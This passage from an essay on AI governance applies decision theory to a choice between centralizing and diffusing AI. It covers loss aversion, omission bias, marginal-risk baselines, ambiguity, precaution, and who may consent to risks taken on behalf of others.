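Ruth weights gains and losses equally, so she would choose diffusion in any country. A person who counts losses double would keep whichever policy the country already has. In a centralized country, this person would count diffusion's better chance of an exceptional future as a possible gain of 4.6 points, but where AI is already diffused, they would count giving up that chance as a loss of 9.2.

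Surveys have found this pattern for other services. Bostrom and Ord cite a survey of Californian electricity customers, some of whom had much more reliable service than others. About 60% of those with reliable service preferred to keep it, and only 6% wanted the cheaper, less reliable service. Of those with the less reliable service, 58% preferred to keep it and 6% wanted the more reliable service.

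### Is releasing AI the act, or restricting it?

Publishing a model's weights usually looks like an act, and keeping them private like an omission. If Amazon had never published Ergo's weights, few people would have asked who was worse off. But when the US government made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026, the restriction was the act, and customers lost models they had been using. Omission bias can therefore favor centralization before a release and diffusion after it.

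The law can also determine which policy requires action. In experiments that Ritov and Baron published in 1992, participants tended to prefer whichever option required no action, even if that meant giving up the status quo. Schweitzer found a separate preference for the status quo when every option required action. These results suggest that a licensing law would be easier to end if it expired automatically, because legislators would have to act to keep AI centralized.

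### What does marginal risk measure?

A model's marginal risk is how much its release would raise risk above a baseline, and the choice of baseline can decide whether the model passes a safety test. Suppose the yearly chance of a serious biological attack would be 1% without AI, is 1.5% with the models already available, and would be 1.6% if a developer released a new one. The new model would add 0.1 percentage points to today's risk, while the new and existing models together would add 0.6 points to the risk without AI. If the limit is 0.2 points, the model passes when the baseline is today's risk and fails when it is the risk without AI.

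A limit measured from today's world lets the total risk grow, as does any limit applied to each release separately. Five successive models that each add 0.1 points would all pass, because each one becomes part of the baseline for the next. Restrictions can accumulate in the same way, since each new licensing or surveillance power may add little to the chance of tyranny already created by a government's existing powers.

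The baseline can also include events that have not happened yet. Suppose two developers are about to publish equivalent models, and publishing one or both would raise the risk by 0.5 points. If each developer assumes the other will publish, both can report a marginal risk of zero, even though the risk would not rise if neither published.

A developer who cannot influence a rival is right to count only what its own release would add, but a regulator who can stop both releases should compare a world with both models to a world with neither. The shared forecast gives the total probability of each outcome under each package, so Ruth and Omar don't have to decide which release caused which part of the risk.

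### Russian roulette or risky surgery?

People also choose different baselines when they argue about whether to build advanced AI at all. Some writers compare building it to Russian roulette, in which a healthy person risks death for no good reason. Bostrom rejects this comparison and prefers risky surgery, because about 170,000 people die every day without superintelligence, so going without it is not safe either. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a global ban in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Bostrom replies that one could equally say that everyone dies if nobody builds it.

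The same risk can be foolish in one case and sensible in another. A healthy person with 40 years left loses an average of 6.7 years by taking a one-in-six chance of immediate death. A patient with one year left gains an average of 7.3 years from surgery that carries the same risk but would let them live for ten years if it succeeded.

Both comparisons can be apt, depending on whether the patient is each living person or humanity as a whole. Humanity can continue through new births, so it may look like a fairly healthy patient taking an unnecessary risk. Bostrom would answer that humanity also faces growing dangers from other technologies, which AI could help to control. The size of those dangers is a factual question, but choosing who counts as the patient is a value judgment. The surgery comparison also assumes that the patient consents.

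In the surgery analogy, Ruth and Omar disagree about whether only a few supervised hospitals should perform the operation or any clinic may try it.

### Errors in drug approval

A drug regulator can err by approving a drug that does more harm than good or by keeping a good drug from patients. The first mistake is easier to see, because doctors can often identify the patients an approved drug harmed. When a patient dies while a good drug awaits approval, the death looks like any other death from the disease, and nobody can prove that the drug would have prevented it.

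The law can add to this imbalance. Baron and Ritov noted in 1994 that American companies could be liable for harm from compulsory vaccines they had made properly, but not for harm from failing to make vaccines. Expected blame seems to matter to parents too. *When taking action means accepting responsibility* linked parents' omission bias to reluctance to vaccinate, because they expected to feel more to blame for side effects. A regulator who expects an inquiry after a bad approval, but not after a long delay, has a similar reason to wait.

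Suppose a new drug has a 90% chance of saving 2,000 lives in its first year and a 10% chance of killing 5,000 people. Another year of trials would show which it does. Approving it now would save 1,800 lives and kill 500 people on average, so a regulator who wants the fewest deaths should approve it. A regulator who gives deaths from approved drugs four times as much weight as deaths from delay should wait, because the 500 deaths count as 2,000. But if the disease were rarer and the drug could save only 200 people, waiting would be right even with equal weights, since approval would save only 180 people on average and still kill 500. Caution about approval is therefore not always a sign of bias.

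As with drug approval, the harm from restricting AI can be harder to trace than the harm from releasing it. If criminals use a published model to shut down a hospital, investigators may be able to trace the attack to that model, but if a restriction delays a cure for five years, nobody can name the patients an earlier cure would have saved. A government that responded only to identifiable victims would restrict AI more than its own values justified. But nobody can recall published weights the way regulators can take a dangerous drug off the market, so it is reasonable to require stronger evidence before publishing weights than before approving a drug with similar risks.

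### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord devised the reversal test to detect status quo bias in responses to proposals to raise human intelligence. If people think that raising some quantity would make things worse, and that lowering it would too, they must believe that the present level is better than any level near it. Few levels are, so these people should explain why the present one is. If they cannot, they may be favoring it only because it is familiar.

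Applied to AI, the test asks someone who opposes stricter licensing whether looser licensing would be an improvement. A person could reject both without bias, because more developers may mean more risk of catastrophe and less risk of tyranny. Suppose each developer adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe, and the chance of tyranny is 9% divided by the number of developers. With Ruth's losses of 90 points for catastrophe and 30 for tyranny, and leaving aside AI's other benefits, the expected losses are

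| Developers | Loss from catastrophe | Loss from tyranny | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 2.70 | 2.79 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.90 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.27 | 1.17 |
| 20 | 1.80 | 0.14 | 1.94 |

On Ruth's values, the best number of licensed developers is five or six. Someone who considers tyranny four times as bad as she does should want about 11. Both can oppose a monopoly and a free-for-all, but neither can defend the existing number just because it exists. On Ruth's values, a country with three developers should license more, and a country with ten should license fewer.

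Bostrom and Ord accept that there can be good reasons to keep a policy that is not the best. Changing it may cost too much, which is why the United States might reasonably keep its traditional units even if the metric system is better. A change might also risk large losses for small gains. But they argue that uncertainty alone is not a reason to avoid change, because the results could be better than expected as well as worse. They also note that the test is weaker for large changes, since a wide range of levels is more likely to contain the best one. The test is therefore more useful for deciding whether to license one more developer than for choosing between Ruth and Omar's two packages.

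Their double reversal test also accounts for the costs of change. Suppose hackers leak the weights of several leading models, and many more people can use them. Someone who likes the present balance might support stricter licensing to restore it. Years later, the leaked models are obsolete, and the stricter rules leave AI more centralized than it was before the leak. If this person would then keep the strict rules, they have a strong reason to support such rules today, even without a leak. If they would loosen the rules, they seem to value the original balance itself, and the test gives no sign of bias.

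### When is a double standard justified?

A double standard can come from a bias, a value or a belief about facts, and we can tell which by considering what would remove it. If Omar supports centralization only when someone describes it as the existing policy, he has a bias, because the description changes nothing he cares about. If he would support publishing weights once developers could recall them, his standard depends on a belief about facts. If he thinks causing a disaster is worse than allowing one with the same consequences, his standard reflects a value, which better forecasts would not change.

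Baron and Ritov (1994) describe an experiment that tests whether people judge causing harm more harshly than allowing it. John, a tennis player, hopes his opponent will fall ill before their match. In one version of the story, he recommends a salad dressing that he knows his opponent is allergic to. In another, he is about to recommend it when his opponent chooses it himself, and John says nothing. Of 33 participants, ten thought John behaved worse when he recommended the dressing, and none thought he behaved worse when he kept quiet.

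Those ten people may sincerely believe that doing harm is worse than allowing it. Baron and Ritov call a preference for omissions a bias because it prevents people from achieving their goals. That criticism is fair to a parent who only wants a child to live, but less fair to one who also cares about not causing the child's death.

Even if doing harm is worse than allowing it, that distinction does not clearly favor either package. Baron and Ritov (2004) concluded that omission bias depends largely on whether someone causes harm directly, rather than on whether they act. A developer who publishes weights contributes to an attack only indirectly, through the attacker's choice. A government that bans publication also harms future patients indirectly, though it directly restricts what the developer may do.

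Loss aversion is harder to classify. In one experiment, researchers randomly gave students either a mug or a chocolate bar, then offered to swap it for the other. About 90% kept what they had. Bostrom and Ord suggest that the students may have grown attached to their gifts, in which case keeping them was not irrational. People could also become attached to an AI system, or build a business around it. A government should count the harm of taking it away as part of the outcome's value, not by doubling every loss.

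The permanence of published weights is a fact that can justify extra caution, because waiting may provide useful information. Suppose the 5% chance of catastrophe under diffusion is an average, with a 75% chance that the true risk is 1% and a 25% chance that it is 17%. If the other outcomes keep their relative chances, diffusion is worth 94.0 points on Ruth's values in the first case and 78.8 in the second, for an average of 90.2. If research will soon show which case is true, a government can keep AI centralized until then. It can choose diffusion if the risk is 1% and keep centralization, worth 86.4, if the risk is 17%:

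0.75 × 94.0 + 0.25 × 86.4 = 92.1

Even Ruth should therefore wait if the loss from waiting is less than 1.9 points. Waiting is worth less if people learn about the dangers mainly by using AI widely. Its value also depends on how quickly safety research progresses. Bostrom's models favor an early launch when progress is very fast, because a short wait is enough, and when it is very slow, because even a long wait achieves little.

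The calculation also assumes that the government can end centralization whenever it likes. The people in charge might use the delay to take power permanently, which would be as hard to undo as publishing the weights. On Ruth's values, a 6% chance of this during the delay would cancel the whole benefit of waiting.

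## What if nobody trusts the probabilities?

Suppose Ruth and Omar stop trusting two figures in their forecast, 5% for catastrophe under diffusion and 9% for tyranny under centralization, and treat them as rough guesses. They agree that the first could be anywhere from 1% to 20% and the second anywhere from 2% to 30%, and neither can say which values are more likely. They still agree about all the facts, including how little they know, but they may choose different policies because they respond differently to not knowing the odds.

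### Known and unknown odds

Economists call a situation ambiguous when people don't know the probabilities. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, used two urns to show why this matters. One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones. The other also holds 100 red and black balls, but the players don't know how many are red. Most people prefer to draw from the first urn if a red ball wins $100, and they still prefer it if a black ball wins instead.

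No probability fits both choices. Let p be the chance of drawing red from the second urn. Someone who prefers the first urn when red wins must think p is below 50%. If they also prefer it when black wins, they must think 1 − p is below 50%, so p is above 50%. A cautious attitude to risk cannot explain this, because even a rule like Buchak's needs a single value for p, so ambiguity aversion, a preference for options whose probabilities are known, is a further value input. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* makes the same distinction. People may focus on the worst case because the probabilities are unclear, or because they think worse outcomes deserve more attention even when the probabilities are clear.

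Ellsberg tried his examples on leading economists and statisticians. Several, including Leonard Savage, made choices that violate Savage's own axioms and stood by those choices after thinking them over. A minority preferred the urn with the unknown mix, and Ellsberg considered them just as reasonable.

Critics doubt that either preference is rational. A player can toss a coin to decide which color to bet on, and then has exactly a 50% chance of winning from the second urn, whatever it contains. A government can't do this, since it can't bet on catastrophe and against it in the same way. Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, agrees with critics that the literature has not shown Ellsberg's choices to be rational. He thinks people should aim for robust choices instead of trying to avoid ambiguity.

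The experiments are also a poor guide to how people feel about AI. The person running an urn experiment usually knows what is in the urn, so participants may be avoiding a bet against someone better informed. In *Is Ambiguity Aversion a Preference*, Chen removed this difference in knowledge, and participants preferred the unknown odds. If the public distrusts uncertain claims about AI because developers know more than they reveal, disclosure might reduce that distrust. People also tend to avoid ambiguity when gains are likely but seek it when they face losses, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *How ambiguity aversion affects investment choices*.

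### Are estimates of AI catastrophe too unreliable for policy?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should not base policy on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. A forecaster can usually justify a probability with past cases or a reliable theory. Car insurers have records of accidents by similar drivers. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can use physics to estimate how often large ones occur. But past animal extinctions and the effects of the Industrial Revolution reveal little about whether people will build superintelligent AI and lose control of it.

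Without such evidence, forecasters rely on judgment, and their judgments differ widely. In one 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the median forecasting expert gave 0.38%.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record would not show which forecaster to believe. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability of an event and another who also knows it but never gives an estimate below 1%. The second could overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten thousandfold, yet under a common scoring rule it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show that the first was better.

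That number is so high partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, most of them about fairly likely events. If both answered the same questions, and each event had a true probability between 0 and 1%, about a thousand questions would be enough. A tournament on rare events could therefore identify some people who exaggerate small risks, but it might not show who was right about AI, since skill at forecasting bank failures or earthquakes may not carry over.

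Narayanan and Kapoor suspect the estimates are too high. People who fear AI may be more likely to forecast its dangers, and under the scoring rule, forecasters score far worse for calling a disaster impossible than for exaggerating its chances. Narayanan and Kapoor set aside possible reasons for underestimation because, in their view, anyone who wants to restrict people's freedom must justify the estimate behind the restriction. Omar could accept everything they say about the evidence and still reject this burden of proof. He might think developers who expose other people to a danger should have to show that it is small.

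One reader asked whether uncertainty also weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's own argument. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how they can be confident that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase that risk. They recommend policies that suit a range of estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible. In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024) asks what range they mean. Hickman, who worked for the forecasting platform Metaculus, points out that "negligible" is itself a rough estimate and that people interpret such words very differently.

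Numbers also make it easier to see when people change their minds. On December 15, 2021, forecasters on Metaculus put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine by the end of 2022 at 34%. Hickman notes that their forecast rose to 45% by January 28 and 70% on February 11. Two days earlier, Al Jazeera had published an article titled "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". The invasion began on February 24. This is good evidence that forecasts can be useful for unusual political events, as Narayanan and Kapoor accept. It is weaker evidence that they can be useful for AI catastrophe, because troops on a border are a much clearer warning than anything forecasters have for AI.

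### How precise must the estimates be?

A government may not need a precise probability to choose the better policy. Let c be the chance of catastrophe under diffusion and t the chance of tyranny under centralization. If either rises, the ordinary future becomes less likely by the same amount, and the other probabilities stay as they were in the shared forecast. On Ruth's values,

EU(diffusion) = 94.7 − 90c

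EU(centralization) = 89.1 − 30t

Diffusion is better whenever

c < 6.2% + t/3

Ruth only needs to know whether c is below this limit. If she were sure that the chance of catastrophe under diffusion was below 6%, she could choose diffusion without estimating the chance of tyranny. If tyranny had a 30% chance under centralization, she could accept up to a 16% chance of catastrophe.

Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, recommends this kind of break-even analysis when regulators know the range of possible outcomes but not their probabilities. If a rule costs $100 million and its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion, regulators should adopt it. The method cannot settle Ruth and Omar's choice because their ranges include values on both sides of the break-even point.

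Someone with Ruth's values who maximizes expected utility and chooses diffusion acts as if c were below the limit, even if they refuse to name a probability. The economist Milton Friedman thought we could treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event. Sunstein replies that an observer could also infer probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make about cars and strangers. The dogs can still face situations in which they don't know the odds. So can people, so a probability inferred from a choice is not evidence that anyone knows the risk.

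### Choosing with a range of probabilities

The table gives the expected utility of each package at the ends of the ranges and in the original forecast.

| Package | Most favorable probability | Shared forecast | Least favorable probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centralization | 88.5 | 86.4 | 80.1 |
| Diffusion | 93.8 | 90.2 | 76.7 |

Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst case is best. Centralization's worst case is 80.1 and diffusion's is 76.7, so a person who follows maximin should choose centralization. Nothing else in the table affects this choice, which would be the same even if diffusion's best figure were 99.

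The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a less pessimistic rule in 1951, which takes a weighted average of the best and worst cases. If w is the weight on the worst case, an option's value is

w × (worst case) + (1 − w) × (best case)

With equal weights, diffusion scores 85.3 and centralization 84.3. The packages tie when w is about 61%, and centralization scores higher above that. Omar could therefore prefer centralization just because he is more pessimistic than Ruth about probabilities that neither of them knows.

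Under minimax regret, a person picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest, where regret is how much worse they do than with the best option they could have chosen. Someone who chooses centralization has the most regret if tyranny turns out to have a 30% chance and catastrophe under diffusion would have had only a 1% chance. They then lose 93.8 − 80.1 = 13.7 points. In the opposite case, someone who chooses diffusion loses 88.5 − 76.7 = 11.8 points. The rule favors diffusion because it counts missed benefits as well as disasters.

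These figures assume that the probabilities of catastrophe and tyranny vary independently, but more capable AI might raise both. If both probabilities are always at the same end of their ranges, the largest regrets fall to 5.3 points for centralization and 3.4 for diffusion, so diffusion is still the choice.

Awkwardly, adding an option nobody would choose can change the result under minimax regret. Suppose a government could also build an enormous defense program, worth 91 points if catastrophe has a 20% chance under diffusion but 75 if it has a 1% chance. The program's largest regret is 18.8 points, so it would not be chosen. But adding it raises diffusion's largest regret to 91 − 76.7 = 14.3, while centralization's stays at 13.7. Centralization now wins, although neither it nor diffusion has changed.

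Ruth and Omar could also keep some confidence in their original forecast. Ellsberg suggested a rule that gives part of the weight to a person's best estimate and the rest to the worst case. On Ruth's values, diffusion wins if the original forecast gets more than about 47% of the weight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses bets on two tennis matches to show why confidence might matter. A person knows that the players in the first match are evenly matched but knows nothing about the players in the second. She should give each player a 50% chance in both matches, but it seems reasonable for her to bet only on the first.

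Someone who wants to keep using expected utility could treat every value in a range as equally likely. The averages are then 10.5% for catastrophe and 16% for tyranny, and diffusion scores about one point higher than centralization. Sunstein considers this assumption arbitrary. One could just as well assume that a probability between 1% and 2% is as likely as one between 10% and 20%, since the upper end of each range is double the lower end. The averages would then be about 6.3% and 10.3%, and diffusion would score three points higher.

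All of these methods still require estimating probabilities, because someone has to choose the ends of the ranges. If the upper limit for catastrophe were 15% instead of 20%, a follower of maximin would switch to diffusion. If it were 25%, a follower of minimax regret would switch to centralization. The two would choose differently only when the upper limit is between about 16% and 22%. Ruth and Omar may have trouble agreeing on that limit for the same reasons they distrusted a single figure.

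Farber (2012), in *Uncertainty*, favors the weighted average for regulation because officials can understand the questions it raises. They must decide which best and worst cases are plausible enough to consider, and how pessimistically to weight them. A central office could set a standard weight and ask agencies to explain any departure from it. This would make the value judgment visible to the officials responsible for it and to critics, who could challenge it.

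Farber finds that the rule supports strict climate policy even for an optimist. Suppose warming would destroy $1,000 trillion of value in the worst case and bring a $1 trillion benefit in the best case. Even if the worst case gets only 1% of the weight, the rule values doing nothing at a loss of about $9 trillion. For nanotechnology, which might bring large benefits as well as serious harm, he recommends safety research and limits on public exposure but would not stop development. AI resembles nanotechnology in its possible benefits and climate change in its worst case, so the choice of weight matters more for AI.

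### Precaution when both policies could end in disaster

When the odds are unknown, people often appeal to the precautionary principle, which holds that uncertainty about a possible harm is no excuse for failing to prevent it. A strict version would forbid any policy that might cause a catastrophe. That would rule out both diffusion, because wide access might allow attacks and accidents, and centralization, because it has a 1% chance of catastrophe and a larger chance of lasting tyranny. Sunstein objects in *The Paralyzing Principle* that there are risks on all sides, so anyone who tried to take precautions against all of them would have to reject every option, including doing nothing.

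Maximin has the same problem if Ruth and Omar apply it directly to outcomes. The worst outcome under both packages is a catastrophe worth 0, so the rule cannot rank them. It favored centralization in the table only because it compared expected utilities, which depend on the ranges of probabilities. When both policies could end in disaster, people can use a precautionary rule to choose between them only if they can say something about how likely each disaster is.

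The philosopher Stephen Gardiner has defended a narrower principle, which Sunstein discusses. Gardiner imagines a choice between two options with unknown odds. The first leads to either $100 or being shot, and the second to either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Choosing the second seems sensible. Following the political philosopher John Rawls, Gardiner recommends maximin when three conditions hold: people have no reliable probabilities, they care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and the other options could have unacceptable results.

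Centralization does not fit the third condition neatly, because it could also have unacceptable results. Whether people care little about the gains depends on their values. Ruth cares about them, because the hope of an exceptional future is worth 5 points to her. But suppose Omar values that future no more than the ordinary one, as he did in the discussion of foregone benefits. Diffusion is then worth between 71.7 and 88.8 points to him. Centralization has the better worst case and the smaller maximum regret (8.7 points against 16.8), and it has the higher weighted average if the worst case gets more than about 3% of the weight. So precaution favors centralization for someone who sees little value in faster progress and considers catastrophe much worse than tyranny.

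Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, calls the maximin rule "a terrible idea" for regulation in general, though he thinks it can be attractive under certain conditions, including some cases where the odds are unknown. In a later article, he argues that Gardiner's version risks being trivial, since anyone would avoid a possible catastrophe if doing so meant giving up almost nothing. Real precautions usually mean giving up a great deal, and eliminating the worst cases from AI would also eliminate large gains in health, safety and wealth. But he rejects the common complaint that maximin requires infinite risk aversion, because it assumes people know the odds. The complaint has more force when they know, for example, that the chance of a terrible outcome is between 0.02% and 0.05%.

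Defenders of precaution also need to exclude far-fetched disasters, and Hopster explains that a catastrophe should be at least minimally plausible before it justifies precautions. That requirement brings back the dispute about estimates, because one side considers an AI takeover a realistic danger and the other considers it speculation. The same requirement applies to tyranny, so a person who counts every imaginable AI disaster but demands strong evidence that a licensing agency could become a tool of oppression is applying the principle inconsistently.

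A consistent principle can still support measures that reduce one danger without increasing another. Suppose a government combined diffusion with better vaccines and more secure infrastructure, and that this halved the chance of catastrophe, whatever that chance is, but lowered the value of the outcome by one point. The new package is worth between 84.7 and 93.3 points. Its worst case is better than that of either original package, and its largest regret is only 3.8 points. It also beats centralization at both ends of the range. Universal surveillance might prevent as many attacks, but the principle would not support it if it made tyranny much more likely.

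Narayanan and Kapoor set a higher standard: they want policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible. The safeguards in this example are worthwhile only if the chance of catastrophe under diffusion is above about 2.2%. Better vaccines might still meet the higher standard, because they would also protect people from natural diseases.

*There is no core to precaution* argues that no single rule captures what people mean by precaution, and draws instead on the varied practices of navigators. For AI, this could mean building several safeguards that do not depend on the same probability estimate.

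### Can anyone produce better estimates?

Most fields that estimate risk already know what can go wrong. Drug regulators may not know how often a new medicine will damage the liver, but they know what liver damage is and how to detect it. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue that people estimating AI risk lack this starting point, because nobody has imagined many of the possible disasters.

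Carpenter and colleagues propose that one team write detailed disaster scenarios and that insurance underwriters then estimate the probability and cost of each. The US government already asks insurers to do part of this for terrorism. In one exercise, a car bomb spreads radioactive cesium across Atlanta. Insurers receive its location, the size of the explosion and the wind direction, and must estimate their losses from property damage, interrupted business and injured workers. Carpenter and colleagues would repeat such exercises regularly for AI and keep the scenario writers independent of the underwriters.

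Their mathematical model adds up the losses from catastrophes that occur at random times. In a simple version, the expected annual loss is the average number of events per year multiplied by the average loss from each. Suppose the writers produce ten scenarios, and the underwriters give each a 1-in-1,000 chance per year and an average cost of $50 billion. The expected loss is

10 × 0.001 × $50 billion = $500 million a year

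An analyst who used only past events would estimate the probability at zero if none of the ten events had ever happened. Carpenter and colleagues also expect the process to curb exaggerated fears, because a detailed story shows every step that would have to go wrong.

The underwriters would still have to judge the probabilities, so Narayanan and Kapoor could repeat their objection. The method looks most promising for serious but limited disasters, such as an attack on a power grid, where engineers know a lot about the damage and insurers have covered similar losses. Insurers have no comparable experience with the end of civilization, and they could not compensate anyone after it.

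Narayanan and Kapoor would rather have forecasters predict nearer events, such as changes in employment or military spending on AI, because people can check the results. Even these forecasts need careful definitions. When they wrote, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence by 2040, but the question defined this by performance on graduate exams. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the estimate but thought it meant little for policy.

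To help Ruth and Omar, forecasters would have to make separate predictions for each package. They could ask how many serious cyberattacks would occur in the next three years if the leading models had open weights, and how many if only licensed companies held them. They would also need to ask about steps toward tyranny, such as whether a government would use emergency powers over AI against its political opponents. Underwriters have little reason to price that danger, so a process built around insurance could produce much better estimates for catastrophe than for tyranny.

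## Whose attitude to risk should decide?

So far, Ruth and Omar have each chosen a policy by their own values, as if only they would live with the result. In practice, a few developers and officials make these choices, and everyone bears the risk. Häggström compares Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, deciding in 2025 whether to release GPT-5, to a taxi driver deciding whether to jump the gap in a canal bridge that has begun to lift. The jump would save five minutes but has a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The driver asks the passengers first, but Altman, Häggström writes, had asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives he might be risking.

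In *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022), Thoma lays out three options for someone choosing for others. They might be free to use any rational risk attitude, including their own. They might always have to use one particular attitude. Or they might have to defer to the attitudes of the people affected.

### A cautious default

Buchak (2019) argues in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change* that we should use a person's own risk attitude if we know it, and otherwise assume the most cautious attitude a reasonable person could have. Buchak (2017) defended the same principle in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*.

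She reasons that nobody could then complain that we took too large a risk with their life. If she drives a carpool and finds that the back seat belts are broken, she needs her passengers' permission to drive them anyway. She doesn't need permission to fix the belts and arrive late, even if they would all have preferred to take the risk. By contrast, if she is choosing ice cream for a friend and doesn't know whether the friend likes chocolate or vanilla, she can pick either, because tastes have no default.

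One objection is that people who end up in a good outcome could complain too, since a bolder choice might have given them a better one. Buchak admits she can't explain why this complaint seems weaker, but she thinks her principle matches how people judge such cases.

Buchak tentatively suggests that a reasonable person could give up to about five times as much weight to the worse half of the possible outcomes as to the better half. Caring only about the worst outcome would be unreasonable. If the risk function is a power of the probability, her limit gives an exponent of about 2.6. With that exponent and Ruth's outcome values, centralization scores 81.3 and diffusion 79.8. An official who shared all of Ruth's values, including her neutral attitude to risk, should therefore still choose centralization for a public whose risk attitudes were unknown. But the official would also need to know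 how the public ranks the outcomes, and Buchak offers no default for that. If people dread tyranny most, the same caution favors diffusion.

Buchak applies the principle to a choice between two climate policies, whose chances of disaster happen to match the chances of catastrophe in the shared forecast.

| Policy | Chance of drastic warming | Value to present people if it happens | Value to future people if it happens | Value to everyone if it doesn't |
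|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited emissions | 5% | −1,000 | −10,000 | 500 |
| Limited emissions | 1% | −1,000 | −10,000 | 0 |

Present and future people should both prefer unlimited emissions if they maximize expected utility. With an exponent of 2.5, present people still prefer unlimited emissions by 344 points, but future people prefer the limits by 516. Buchak argues that future people's preference should prevail because they are at least as numerous as present people and have more to lose.

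Buchak argues that a small group can decide for a larger one only if the larger group has authorized it or the small group is representative. We therefore can't just assume that future people share our attitude to risk, since they have authorized nobody and we have little evidence about their attitudes. AI developers have a similar problem with people alive today, who didn't elect them, differ from them in wealth, and may differ from them in appetite for risk.

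### People who might never exist

Buchak's example assumes that the same future people will exist under either policy, but an AI catastrophe that ended civilization would prevent them from being born. In *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, Mogensen (2024) argues that no known way of combining people's risk attitudes gives acceptable results in such cases.

In the working-paper version, Mogensen (2022) starts his argument with a fixed population of two people, who each have a welfare of 5. A coin toss would give one of them 11 and the other 0. Their total welfare would certainly rise from 10 to 11, so someone who looks only at the total should toss the coin. But if both people square their probabilities, the toss is worth only 0.5² × 11 = 2.75 to each, and both would refuse it.

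Mogensen thinks respecting people's attitudes to risk means working out what a gamble is worth to each person before combining the results. Pettigrew instead proposes averaging people's risk functions, with extra weight for cautious people, and applying the average to total welfare. If Ruth and Omar did this, with Omar cubing his probabilities, centralization would come out ahead only if Omar's attitude got more than about 61% of the weight. Mogensen objects that a method like this can override what everyone wants, as it would with the coin toss, so respect for individuals can't be the reason to use it. In *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance*, Nebel makes a similar objection to Buchak's own way of extending her view to groups.

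Starting with each person is difficult when some people might never exist. Consider a woman who will be born in 2150 unless a catastrophe ends civilization first. To calculate what each package is worth to her, we need her welfare in every outcome, but she has no welfare level if a catastrophe prevents her birth. Under the shared forecast, much depends on what value we assign to that outcome.

One way is to consider only the futures in which she exists. Her chance of at least an ordinary future is then 90.9% under centralization and 98.9% under diffusion, and only diffusion gives her any chance of an exceptional one. She should prefer diffusion however cautious she is, because the calculation no longer includes the catastrophe. If we instead assign her a welfare of 0 where she doesn't exist, Buchak's default favors centralization again, by 81.3 to 79.8. Mogensen finds it incredible that people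 who never exist could have any level of welfare, even zero.

He also considers a rule that first calculates what a gamble is worth to the members of each possible population if that population exists, then ranks the populations by those values and applies the risk function again. In one example, adding a person with a life worth living lowers a gamble's value from 6.7 to 4.6, although nobody else's welfare changes. With the extra person, two outcomes contain the same population, so the rule groups them, and grouping outcomes can change the value that Buchak's formula gives.

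Mogensen accepts that we could apply the cautious default only to people who are certain to exist, but says this would make it largely irrelevant to the long-run future. The default would still be relevant to AI if a catastrophe could come within decades, because its victims would include billions of people alive today.

### Can everyone consent to the risk?

A developer could ask people about their attitudes to risk instead of guessing. Doctors must ask their patients before they operate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* points out that this requirement is strong because it lets one patient with no expertise overrule many experts. But a doctor usually treats one patient at a time, and Asveld (2006), in *Informed consent in fields of medical and technological practice*, names scale as one of the most prominent differences between medicine and technology.

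If everyone affected by a project had a veto, almost no large project could go ahead. Even if only one person in a million objected to a new AI model, 8,000 people would veto it. Häggström notes that this rule would have halted the technological progress that made societies rich. He also cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who argues that anything weaker than a veto doesn't count as informed consent, because people can't opt out.

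Hansson also objects to applying medical consent to engineering because nobody can list exactly who a project will affect, and because consent only lets people accept or reject a finished proposal, when they may want to help design the alternatives. Ruth and Omar might both prefer a compromise that neither package offers, such as licensed developers under strong public oversight.

Vetoes would also block restrictions on AI. Centralization exposes people to a risk of tyranny, so people who fear tyranny would veto a licensing law, just as others would veto open weights. The country would then keep its existing policy, even though no one had consented to that policy either.

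Häggström concludes that the public should consent collectively, through democratic elections. AI risk would have to be central to the campaigns, and voters would have to understand it. In August 2025 he thought neither condition held. He adds that AI companies' plans would need this consent even without a risk of extinction, because their success would transform work and the rest of society.

National elections only partly solve the problem. About 4% of the world's people live in the United States, so even an overwhelming vote there would leave most of those at risk without a say. Buchak's conditions for letting a small group decide would not be met, since other countries have not authorized American voters to choose for them.

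### Who gains most from taking the risk?

People's interests in AI differ even when they share the same forecast and attitude to risk. Bostrom finds that people who are old, sick or poor should prefer an earlier launch of superintelligence if they consider only themselves.

Suppose a ten-year delay would cut the risk of a fatal launch from 20% to 10%, and a successful launch would bring very long lives. An 80-year-old with a 50% chance of surviving the delay has an 80% chance of benefiting from a launch now and a 45% chance if it is delayed. A 25-year-old who is 99% likely to survive the delay should wait, because waiting raises the chance of benefiting from 80% to 89%.

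Poverty adds to the conflict because people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, despite having younger populations, and their present lives are harder. Bostrom argues that a government that gives extra weight to the worst off should therefore favor a faster launch. One could object that dying before about 70 is a misfortune but that living much longer adds little. The young would then have the stronger claim, since only they could die before reaching a normal lifespan. Bostrom thinks this view confuses age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it.

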